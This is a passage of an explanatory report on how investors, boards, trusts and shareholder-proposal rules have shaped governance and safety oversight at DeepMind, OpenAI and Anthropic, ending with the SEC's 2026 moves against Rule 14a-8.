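Two years later Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to speed up progress and avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become its chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). A division's chairman has only the authority its owner gives him, so any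 safeguard that depended on Hassabis personally now looks weaker than it did in 2014.

### A board seat that came with a grant

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to sell. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gained influence through a donation. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) sets out the terms. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other director.

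A donor has weaker rights than a shareholder. It has no shares to sell if it changes its mind, and no vote in electing directors. A nonprofit's directors usually choose their own successors, so a donor whose representative leaves the board may have no right to name another. Open Philanthropy could decline to renew its three-year grant to OpenAI, but that threat would matter only if OpenAI still needed the money.

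OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing this larger grant. It expected the partnership to do more good than the money. Its staff thought OpenAI and DeepMind were the two leading groups openly trying to build AI that could transform society. They also thought that if the two groups succeeded within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any organisation that worked only on the risks. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what their developers intend), careful study of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

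Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were already technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. They probably helped Karnofsky get OpenAI to listen to him, but they also made it harder for him to judge the laboratory as an outsider would.

Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI as larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, OpenAI must have been getting something else from the deal, the endorsement of a respected funder of safety work. Open Philanthropy itself wrote that OpenAI had significant income from other sources, which partly supports his argument. But Open Philanthropy also wanted some endorsement in return. One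 of its stated aims was to make safety research more respectable within the industry, and having a safety advocate on a leading laboratory's board would help.

### What the seat achieved

Open Philanthropy said it would ask each year whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI’s activities". Its people have since answered only in general terms. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the board seat allowed Open Philanthropy to help with governance at a crucial early time. Someone on the funder's side later wrote that Karnofsky had made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them, but that it is hard to prove what any one director changed. In the same online discussion, another person recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing.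 This second-hand account cannot be verified.

In 2019, while Karnofsky was a director, OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control to raise money from investors, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. Karnofsky didn't prevent this change, but he may not have wanted to, since OpenAI's leaders believed donations couldn't pay for enough computing power.

The grant may also have done harm by speeding OpenAI up. The person on the funder's side thought this unlikely, because OpenAI would have started with or without the grant and, with less money, would probably have gone to investors and become a for-profit sooner. A critic replied that this kind of research is a gamble and that money buys more attempts. If each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of a breakthrough, a laboratory with $100 million would have a 63% chance of at least one, and another $30 million would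 raise it to 73%. If the laboratory could already count on $300 million, the same $30 million would raise its chances by little more than one percentage point. The harm therefore depends on how much OpenAI could have raised elsewhere, as in Tallinn's case.

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the same year. She shared many of its concerns but did not represent it on the board. Some critics think Open Philanthropy's worst mistake was not fighting for a lasting right to the seat. Without one, its influence depended on who was on the board.

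### November 2023

By November 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but like the other investors it had no vote on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had warned its investors that its mission came before their returns and that they might lose everything. On 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", a phrase that The Week's *How OpenAI went from an altruistic nonprofit to typical Big Tech startup* described as relatively vague. Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

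The investors had no formal way to reverse Altman's firing, but they pressed for his return, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. Toner and most of the other directors who had voted against him left. Adam D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him on the new board.

Microsoft's strongest move was offering to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Microsoft also supplied the computers on which OpenAI trained and ran its models, had not yet paid all the money it had promised, and held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. It could have continued OpenAI's work with the company's former staff, at least for a time.

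The investors' money had also given the staff a reason to side with the investors. Many employees held stakes in the for-profit company, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to lead a purchase of some of those stakes at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Employees who expected to sell shares that winter might have had nothing to sell if the company fell apart. In *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, argues that the staff wanted Altman back because of their interest in the for-profit. The nonprofit's original staff had moved to the company, so hardly anyone except the directors remained to speak for the nonprofit.

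Money may not have been the only motive. Some employees were loyal to Altman, and others were angry that the board wouldn't tell them what he had done. Signing also carried little risk. Some of the 700 might well have stayed if it had come to a mass departure, and Microsoft would have had to compensate the rest for their lost shares. But the directors had to decide within days, and they couldn't know how many people were bluffing.

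Even a director who cared only about safety had a reason to give in. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have built similar models inside an ordinary listed company with no nonprofit overseeing them, and the board would have kept full authority over a company with almost no employees.

The directors disputed that this was a fight in which investors defeated caution. In her resignation statement, Toner (2023) wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, not a desire to slow OpenAI's work. Supervision still matters for safety, because a board that can't dismiss its chief executive for misleading it will find it hard to stop him from releasing a dangerous model. The investors may have wanted only to protect their money, but they showed future directors that they could lose their seats for dismissing Altman.

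### Microsoft's observer seat

After Altman's return, Microsoft became a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board. The seat would have been most useful in another crisis, because Microsoft would have heard about it before the directors acted.

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, less than eight months after gaining it. Microsoft said it could step back because the new board had made enough progress. Competition regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union had also been asking how much control Microsoft had over OpenAI. The seat was evidence of such control, which was awkward for a company that both supplied OpenAI and competed with it.

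Microsoft lost little by giving up its observer seat on OpenAI's board, because OpenAI still needed Microsoft's computers and the two companies' executives could talk whenever they liked. Most early backers aren't in that position. If Karnofsky had lost access to board meetings in 2018, Open Philanthropy would have lost most of what it wanted from the grant.

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's for-profit company originally limited how much investors could earn. When it became a public benefit corporation in 2025, investors received ordinary shares without that limit. The change benefited them financially and removed one of the features that had set OpenAI apart from other startups.

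The clearest new safeguards came from public officials. The attorneys general of California and Delaware oversee charities in their states, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose the plan. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with Tyler Whitmer, reports that both attorneys general kept their power to regulate OpenAI and gained new rights under their agreements with the organization. Each year, they can meet the nonprofit's board twice and senior staff four times. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice of any change that might weaken their monitoring.

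OpenAI's nonprofit received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion, compared with the 10% to 20% it would have received under the original proposal. It also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years. The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the deal was fair to the nonprofit.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI through special rights over the choice of directors. Its shares alone wouldn't give it control, since other holders own nearly three quarters of the company. The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee drawn from its own board, which 80,000 Hours says has direct power over safety decisions. Paul Christiano, who was advising Open Philanthropy when it made its grant, has since joined the Foundation's board. He is one of the best-known alignment researchers, and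 the kind of director that Open Philanthropy wanted in 2017.

The committee still has to be willing to use its power when a lot of money is at stake. The directors in 2023 had all the formal authority they needed. If the committee blocked a model that investors and staff were counting on, it might face the same threats the directors did. By the time of the restructuring, the company was worth about six times as much as in 2023.

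### Who could afford to walk away

The table separates the rights that each group could enforce from the pressure it could apply without them.

| Who | Formal rights | Informal leverage | What they pushed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn at DeepMind, before 2014 | About 1% of the shares; a board seat, dates unclear | Access to the founders | Caution |
| DeepMind's managers, 2014–2021 | An ethics board reportedly agreed at the sale | They could resign | Independence from Google |
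| Open Philanthropy at OpenAI, 2017–2021 | One board seat, with no clear right to keep it | Weekly visits and personal ties | Safety research and policy work |
| Microsoft and other investors, 2023 | No vote on the board | Computing, unpaid funds, job offers and the staff's shares | Altman's return |
| Attorneys general, 2025 | Legal authority over charities | Publicity and the power to delay | A stronger nonprofit and more oversight |

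Tallinn's reason for investing helps to explain why cautious backers had so little leverage. If careless investors are ready to replace him, he can buy shares without speeding the company up, but the founders have no reason to fear losing him. They would have to listen to him only if nobody else would pay, and in that case his money would be driving the work forward.

Most cases fall between these extremes, because replacing an investor usually costs the founders something. Suppose they could replace a cautious investor's $2 million only by selling shares at a 10% discount. They would have to give up about $220,000 more in shares to raise the same amount, so they should be willing to spend up to that much on safety measures to keep the investor. That might pay one researcher for a year, but it wouldn't persuade them to delay a product that could earn hundreds of millions of dollars.

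A board seat partly avoids this problem, because a director can persuade or outvote her colleagues without threatening to withdraw money. But when OpenAI's directors outvoted Altman, the people they needed to run the company refused to accept the result.

Employees could use the same threat to demand caution. If 700 of them had threatened to leave unless OpenAI delayed a model, the board would have found them just as hard to ignore. Broccardo and colleagues expected such pressure to work well where skilled staff are hard to replace. But OpenAI, like most startups, paid its staff partly in shares, so a long delay would have cost them money too.

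## What influence did early investors gain at Anthropic?

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 to start Anthropic, and Tallinn contacted him as soon as he heard. Tallinn and Amodei already knew each other through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky founded. Tallinn had once offered to fund safety research at OpenAI but in the end contributed no money. He had joined DeepMind's second funding round and owned about 1% of the company, but at Anthropic he could lead the first round, when an investor usually has the most say over the terms.

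### Two rounds from sympathetic investors

Anthropic (2021) announced in May that the round had raised $124 million. Besides Tallinn, the investors included Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Polaris Ventures). Amodei said the company expected to focus on research in the near term, a plan that would have appealed to few venture capitalists.

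Sam Bankman-Fried led the second round, which raised $580 million in 2022. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and had promised much of his fortune to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. FTX collapsed that November, and the people managing its bankruptcy later sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors.

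Some early investors thought they had obtained a promise about how Anthropic would behave. Moskovitz and Singh reportedly believed after talks with Amodei that the company would build powerful models for research but wouldn't push the frontier by releasing them first. Anthropic employees have since described this as a general aim at the time, not a commitment. In March 2024 the company released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier. Perhaps the investors misunderstood Amodei, or perhaps he changed his mind. Either way, they could have enforced a limit on releases only if they had put it in a contract, and no such clause is publicly known.

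### The director Tallinn wanted

Tallinn argued for giving a board seat to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at Open Philanthropy and had been executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and didn't ask for one himself. He told Semafor that he wanted "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about". Muehlhauser got a seat, and by 2023 he was one of four directors, alongside Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital.

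It is hard to say whom Muehlhauser represented. Tallinn had backed him, but Open Philanthropy paid his salary with money from Moskovitz, another investor in the first round. Legally, he represented neither investor. The funders, the founders and the director meant to oversee them all came from the same small circle. Muehlhauser's role included supervising Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, who was Karnofsky's wife.

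Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in May 2024. Anthropic said he wanted to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, and he said the seat conflicted with that organisation's AI policy work. Open Philanthropy funded research and advocacy on how governments should regulate companies like Anthropic, so a critic could easily have accused him of writing rules for his own firm. Some people concerned about AI risk thought he should have left Open Philanthropy instead. They argued that it could have found somebody else with similar views, whereas seats on the board of a leading developer were scarce.

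He gave up less than it seemed, because his seat was due to pass to the Long-Term Benefit Trust in July. But the trust did not add another director until May 2025. For about a year, the board consisted of the two Amodeis, Razavi and Jay Kreps, a software executive, and only the founders had made careers in AI safety.

Neither Muehlhauser nor Anthropic has named a decision that went differently because he was a director. Daniela Amodei thanked him for helping the company grow in line with its mission, but companies thank almost every departing director, so her thanks are weak evidence of his influence.

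### Shares without votes

Anthropic's largest investors had fewer formal rights than Tallinn's group. By May 2024 Google and Amazon had together invested about $6 billion, and each owned less than 15% of the company. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that neither held voting shares. He said the same of the second-round investors, so whoever bought FTX's stake could not vote on who sat on the board. In the 2026 prospectus, strategic partners still had only minimal voting rights, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

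Non-voting shares let Anthropic raise billions from two AI competitors while keeping them out of board elections. The shares also protected the founders and the trust. Under one provision of the 2024 charter, holders of 85% of the votes could eventually change the trust's powers. Suppose the company had 1,000 shares, with 100 held by the founders and 400 by non-voting investors. Changing the trust's powers would then take 510 of the 600 votes, and the other voting shareholders would have only 500, so they would need some of the founders' votes. If every share carried a vote, the change would take 850 votes, and the other shareholders would have 900, enough to make it without the founders.

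Investors without votes can still apply pressure. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 but helped bring Altman back. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic with computing power as well as money, and a company that expects to raise more soon has a reason to keep its existing investors happy. When Amodei told staff about plans to seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, he wrote that the prospect of investment in future rounds could give such backers "some soft power". He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without conceding anything, and holding firm if investors asked for more.

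Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a research group, doubted that the structure would survive a cash shortage. He told TIME that the board might then feel obliged to accept a bad deal with a big technology company to keep Anthropic in business. Anthropic hasn't faced such a shortage. By October 2026 it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion, according to the blogger Zvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The round that Tallinn led supplied less than a thousandth of the $141 billion.

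### The trust

The first investors also accepted a limit on their own power. The investment documents for the first round already included an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, called the "Long-Term Benefit Committee", according to a footnote in Anthropic's 2023 announcement of the trust. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023. The company meanwhile reworked the idea with its lawyers, and the trust replaced the committee when the third funding round closed that May.

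*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by three of those lawyers, describes how the trust works. It holds a special class of shares, called Class T, which have almost no financial value but carry the right to elect some of the company's directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees, who own no part of Anthropic and serve one-year terms. The company chose the first five, and the trustees choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, but the company can refuse on certain grounds, such as customers' confidentiality.

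The trust could at first elect one of five directors, then two, then three. Anthropic reached its fundraising milestones early, so the trust gained its second seat in July 2024 and its third in November. The company wanted a gradual start partly because it regarded the trust as an experiment and partly because it thought a young firm works best with few people to consult. Investors in the third and later rounds received their own seat in the same deal. Razavi, who had led the third round for Spark Capital, was still the only outside investor on the board in 2026, according to The Currency.

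### How stockholders could overrule the trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust included what the company called a failsafe, which allowed a large enough majority of stockholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic didn't say at first how large that majority had to be. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked developers' safety practices, argued that nobody could judge the trust without that number. Stockholders might never need to use the power, because trustees who knew they could lose their role might avoid doing anything investors disliked.

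The website then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* describes two ways stockholders could approve a change, neither of which counted non-voting shares or the trust's own shares.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by three groups | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of first-round shares, and of other preferred shares with votes | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of first-round shares, and 75% of other preferred shares with votes |
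| One combined vote | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

The first route gave Tallinn and the other first-round investors the most durable formal power they are known to have gained. Holders of more than half of the first-round shares could block the founders and later investors from using it. The founders and later investors could still try the second route, where first-round shares counted only as part of the total. The number of votes each group held was private, so outsiders couldn't tell how hard it would be to reach 85%.

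An amendment to the charter also needed the support of at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust had chosen three directors, at least two of them would have to vote for any amendment that weakened it. The trust could also remove a director it had chosen. AI Lab Watch agreed that this was strong protection, but noted that a separate document, the trust agreement, was still secret and might offer an easier way around it. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who drafted both documents, write that the charter and the agreement use the same process for major amendments. If their account is accurate, it answers part of that concern.

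The agreement also lets some stockholders enforce the trust. An ordinary trust has beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect them, but this one exists for a purpose rather than for beneficiaries, so someone else has to be able to sue. Morley and colleagues say the company can, as can groups of stockholders who have owned a large enough share for long enough. AI Lab Watch feared that investors would use this right to restrain the trustees. An investor who thought the trustees were neglecting safety could also use it. Tallinn's group would be among the first to have owned shares for long enough, but each new funding round made it harder for them to hold a large enough share.

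### What the trust could do

Even if nobody could overrule the trust, it would act only through the directors it picks. During the weekend after OpenAI dismissed Altman, Anthropic's investors and customers kept asking Israel whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, partly because directors chosen by the trust owe duties to stockholders, as other directors do. Those duties reassured investors, but they would worry someone who wanted the board to be able to stop a dangerous project whatever the consequences for stockholders.

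The trust's defenders reply that directors with the same duties can have different incentives. A founder with billions of dollars of stock loses far more from a delayed release than an outside director does. They also point out that the trustees advise on changes to the company's safety policy, and see reports on a new model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before the company releases it. On this view the trust is a backstop and would have a quiet record while the company behaves well, but a powerless trust would have a quiet record too.

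In June 2026, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that describes Anthropic's structure as preferable to OpenAI's but notes that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. By October, the founders had arranged to hold 50.1% of the general votes, and Zvi concluded that they and the employees together could overrule the trust.

The trust was slow to use its right to elect directors. According to press reports at the time, it was supposed to elect its first in autumn 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice of Kreps until May 2024. Anthropic announced the appointment of Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, a year later. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board in February 2026, and Anthropic announced later that year that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Before Narasimhan arrived, at most three of the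 six directors could have been the trust's choices, so the trust went more than a year without the majority it had been entitled to since November 2024.

None of these directors came from AI safety research. Narasimhan has taken more than 35 medicines through development and approval, relevant experience for a company that must decide when a product is safe enough to release. He and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

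The trustees changed in a similar way. The first five included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Jason Matheny, head of the policy research organisation RAND. Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post. In 2026 Anthropic announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, would join Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Their backgrounds are in economics, global health, national security and law. Zvi called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". That may be enough if the main danger is that managers break their own rules, but it is less reassuring if the rules are too weak, because the trustees would then have to recognise a technical problem that the company's own researchers had missed or played down.

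### Tallinn's verdict

In April 2023, a month before the trust took its final form, Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". He saw people who were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the danger. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful models. Anthropic didn't sign it, and Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said it had a policy of not signing petitions.

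This is the clearest public case of Anthropic going against an early investor's wishes. Tallinn had led the company's first funding round less than two years earlier, but he could not get it to sign, even though signing would have created no legal obligation.

He had mixed feelings about the investment from the start. He was glad that a safety-focused laboratory would exist, but he called it "proliferation" because another strong competitor might make everyone hurry. As at DeepMind, the harm depends on whether others would have funded the company. If ordinary venture funds would have supplied the $124 million six months later, the first round brought Anthropic's models forward by up to six months. In return, the investors got a director they trusted and a clause about a future committee. If nobody else would have funded a research company with no product, the investors were responsible for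 its existence.

Tallinn still thought Anthropic was far more safety-conscious than any other laboratory he had seen. But he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems, and he wanted governments to cap the computing power developers may use to train them.

### Investors or founders?

Anthropic's investors may deserve part of the credit for its early caution, though TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes one example as Amodei's own decision. In 2022, the company had a working version of Claude about three months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and held it back for more safety testing. An ordinary venture capitalist would probably have objected, since being first was worth a great deal of money. Amodei wanted to avoid starting a race, and later said the delay was probably right but "not totally clear-cut", because the race began anyway.

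Tallinn looked for founders who shared his fears about AI, and Amodei had good reason to prefer investors with the same concerns. When investors and founders want the same thing, it is impossible to tell from the company's conduct which of them caused it. The studies of private engagement also can't separate investors' influence from what companies already wanted to do.

The committee in the 2021 documents is the best place to look for any difference the early investors made. Amodei says he wanted a structure that could handle risks to the public, and Morley and colleagues, who were working for the company, also trace the trust to the founders' commitment to social good. The investors may only have accepted a clause that others would have struck out. Spark Capital accepted the trust in 2023, which suggests that a conventional investor could tolerate it. But by then Anthropic had a product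 and a choice of backers, and it gave the new investors a board seat in the same deal. It had much less to bargain with in 2021. Drafts of the 2021 contract would show who proposed the committee and whether anybody resisted it, but neither side has published them.

Board minutes would help too, especially if they showed Muehlhauser arguing against the founders and winning. Without them, outsiders can only compare the company's behaviour before and after he left. He was a director in 2023, when Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models. That version committed the company to define the tests for each higher level of danger before it trained models at the level below. In October 2024, five months after he resigned, Anthropic dropped that commitment in a new version. Muehlhauser might have prevented the change had he stayed. But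 the company was also much closer to building models at the next level by then, which made the promise harder to keep, and the founders might have dropped it whoever was on the board.

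## What rules let shareholders put AI risk to a vote?

Someone with a few thousand dollars of Alphabet or Amazon stock can't take concerns directly to the founders, as Tallinn could at the laboratories he backed. But since 1942, Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, has let small shareholders put proposals to a vote of all shareholders at the company's expense. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the rule.

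Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print a shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement and put it on its proxy card. The company sends both to shareholders before the annual meeting. The proxy statement describes the items on the ballot, and shareholders use the proxy card to tell someone else how to vote for them. The rule matters because nearly all the votes are in before the meeting opens, so a proposal that a shareholder first raises at the meeting has almost no chance of passing.

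### One proposal, from purchase to vote

Suppose a retired engineer wants a listed AI developer to report on how it tests models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The SEC's rule *Shareholder proposals* requires her to have continuously owned voting shares worth at least $2,000 for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one year. She can't add a friend's shares to her own to reach the minimum.

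These waiting periods are long for a field that changes so quickly. If an accident alarmed an investor in January 2027 and she bought $25,000 of stock that week, she would be a month short of the required year of ownership at a typical December deadline, so shareholders would first vote on her proposal in spring 2029.

A shareholder may file only one proposal per meeting, and the proposal and her supporting argument may not exceed 500 words in total. She must offer times to meet the company between 10 and 30 days after filing, and promise to keep her shares until the annual meeting. If she sells early, or if nobody presents the proposal at the meeting, the company can leave out her proposals for the next two calendar years. A campaign group can handle all this for her if she authorises it in writing.

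The table gives the latest date for each step at a company that dated its last proxy statement 10 April 2026 and plans to file the next one exactly a year later.

| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| 11 December 2026 | The company receives the proposal |
| 25 December 2026 | The company tells her about any procedural mistake |
| 8 January 2027 | She corrects the mistake |
| 20 January 2027 | The company tells her and the SEC why it intends to leave the proposal out |
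| 11 March 2027 | The company sends her its argument against the proposal |
| 10 April 2027 | The company files its proxy statement |

The two sides often negotiate during these months, and she may withdraw the proposal in return for, say, a shorter report than she wanted. In 2021, proponents withdrew 49% of environmental and social proposals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026). Settlement terms are often private and no central register exists, so outsiders may never learn what a company conceded.

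If the talks fail, the company can print its reasons for opposing her proposal. The rule sets no word limit on the company's reply and gives her no space to answer it, though she can complain to the SEC if the reply is false or misleading.

A majority vote would not bind the board, but directors who ignore one can lose support. The Congressional Research Service notes that ISS, one of the two leading proxy advisers (firms that advise investors how to vote), adopted a policy in 2000 of generally recommending votes against directors who fail to act on a proposal that won a majority. Its rival, Glass Lewis, expects some response from the board once support for a proposal passes 30%.

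A company can leave out a proposal if shareholders voted on substantially the same subject within the past three calendar years and support in the most recent vote was too low. The minimum is 5% of the votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three or more times.

These percentages include the founders' votes. Suppose the founders cast 60% of the votes and oppose the proposal. To reach the three minimums, it would need 12.5%, then 37.5%, then 62.5% of everyone else's votes. A proposal that three in five outside votes supported would get only 24% of the total, so the company could leave it off the ballot after a third vote. The limits also apply to later proposals on the same subject from other shareholders. A badly written proposal that won 4% in May 2027 could keep its subject off the ballot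 until 2031.

### Why a request to stop a model would probably fail

The rule gives companies 13 grounds for leaving out a proposal that meets the formal requirements. One covers requests that the company has already "substantially implemented". SEC staff have applied it when a company's existing practice met a proposal's essential aim without matching its terms. A developer that publishes a safety policy could use this ground to leave out the engineer's proposal, even if she thinks the policy is too weak.

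The most contested ground for leaving out a shareholder proposal is that it deals with "ordinary business operations", which involves two tests. Under the first, a company can leave out a proposal about everyday tasks, such as hiring staff or choosing suppliers, unless it raises a social issue important enough to go beyond daily management. Under the second, a company can leave out a proposal that "micromanages" it by trying to direct it too closely, even on a subject of obvious public importance.

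Older rulings give some idea of how a proposal on training or releasing an AI model would fare. In 1976 the SEC wrote that a power company could not exclude a proposal against building a nuclear plant as "ordinary business", because nuclear power raised serious economic and safety questions. A campaigner could make the same argument about training a model that might cause mass harm.

Later court decisions favour the company. In 1992 a federal appeals court let DuPont leave out a proposal asking it to stop making chlorofluorocarbons a year earlier than it planned. The court seemed to accept that these chemicals were a significant issue, but thought a one-year difference in timing was a matter for managers. A request to delay a model by six months looks very similar. In 2015 another appeals court let Walmart leave out Trinity Church's proposal about gun sales because choosing what to sell is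 the essence of a retailer's business. The same reasoning would cover an AI developer's choice of which models to release.

A proposal that asks for a report is much less likely to be excluded. In January 2024, SEC staff refused to let Apple and Disney use the ordinary-business ground to exclude a trade-union federation's proposals for reports on their use of AI. But at the time, staff were following 2021 guidance that favoured proposals on social issues.

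The SEC replaced that guidance on 12 February 2025 with Staff Legal Bulletin 14M. Under the new bulletin, staff consider whether an issue is significant to the company itself, as well as to society. For example, an energy company might have to include a climate proposal that a software company could leave out. The change probably matters little for Microsoft or Meta, which would struggle to argue that AI is insignificant to their business. A restaurant chain that uses a chatbot has a better case for leaving out an AI proposal.

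The bulletin's stricter approach to micromanagement is a bigger obstacle at the AI developers, because it makes proposals easier to exclude the more precisely they would restrain a company. It revives guidance from 2019, under which a company could leave a request for yearly reports on short-, medium- and long-term emissions targets off the ballot, but had to include one asking "if and how" it planned to cut emissions. An AI developer could probably exclude a proposal that named the test results at which it must stop training. A proposal asking whether and how the board would decide to stop would have a better chance of reaching the ballot.

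The bulletin also came out after most shareholders had filed proposals for that year's meetings. Caroline Crenshaw, then an SEC commissioner, listed AI among the subjects of the affected proposals. In *Statement On Staff Legal Bulletin 14M* (Crenshaw, 2025), she objected that companies could revise their arguments for exclusion, while most shareholders could no longer rewrite their proposals.

### The SEC stops judging disputes

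For decades, SEC staff settled most disputes over whether a company could exclude a shareholder proposal. The company asked for a "no-action letter", in which staff said they would not recommend enforcement if it left the proposal out. The letters were not binding, and either side could still go to court, but both usually treated them as final. A shareholder could defend her proposal by writing to the SEC, without hiring a lawyer.

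In October 2025 Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, questioned whether Delaware law gives shareholders any right to make advisory proposals, and suggested that Delaware companies might be able to leave them off the ballot altogether. By some estimates about 98% of proposals are advisory, so this would have removed nearly all of them. But over the following season SEC staff received no requests to exclude a proposal as improper under state law, according to the SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

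On 17 November 2025, SEC staff stopped ruling on all other grounds for exclusion, citing a backlog after a government shutdown. A company could declare that it had a reasonable basis for leaving a proposal out, and staff would reply that they did not object, without checking the claim (SEC, 2025). The rule still puts the burden of proof on the company, but a shareholder who wanted to challenge an exclusion had to sue.

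In 2026, none of the seven proposals that Amazon sought to exclude reached a vote. One company's results can't show what difference the SEC's withdrawal made, since staff might have sided with Amazon on some of the seven under the old system. But without staff review, the shareholders had no cheap way to find out whether Amazon was entitled to exclude their proposals.

*Filling The Void* (2026), a review of the proxy season by the law firm A&O Shearman, found no sign that companies in general were unusually aggressive in excluding shareholder proposals. Shareholders submitted 627 proposals, 19% fewer than in 2025, and 63.5% of them went to a vote, up from 60% the year before. Social proposals fell most steeply, from 209 to 141, while corporate governance proposals rose by about 21%.

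A higher share of proposals reached a vote, but that figure leaves out any proposals that shareholders didn't file because they expected the company to exclude them. A&O Shearman suggests that proponents moved towards governance subjects because these were safer. Social and environmental proposals had already been declining for several years, though, so the SEC's decision can't account for the whole fall.

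Shareholders sued six companies over exclusions that season, after about 50 years with hardly any such lawsuits. Three of the cases settled, one favoured the shareholder, and two largely favoured the companies, though one of those two is still pending. AT&T agreed to print a proposal on workforce diversity soon after several New York pension funds sued. A pension fund can afford to sue, but doing so would cost the engineer far more than her shares are worth.

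On 14 August 2026 SEC staff stopped replying altogether. Companies must still send the SEC their reasons for excluding a proposal 80 days before filing the proxy statement. In *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*, the lawyers Keel, May and colleagues (2026) expect this last step to change little, because the replies it ended had never involved reviewing a company's reasons.

### The case for abolishing the rule

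On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to leave shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents (*Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals*, 2026). It mainly argues that it never had the power to make Rule 14a-8.

Rule 14a-8 rests on Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which makes it unlawful to ask shareholders for their proxies in breach of rules the SEC finds "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026), the SEC now thinks this broad wording allows it only to ban misleading statements and require disclosure. On this reading, only state law can determine what shareholders may propose.

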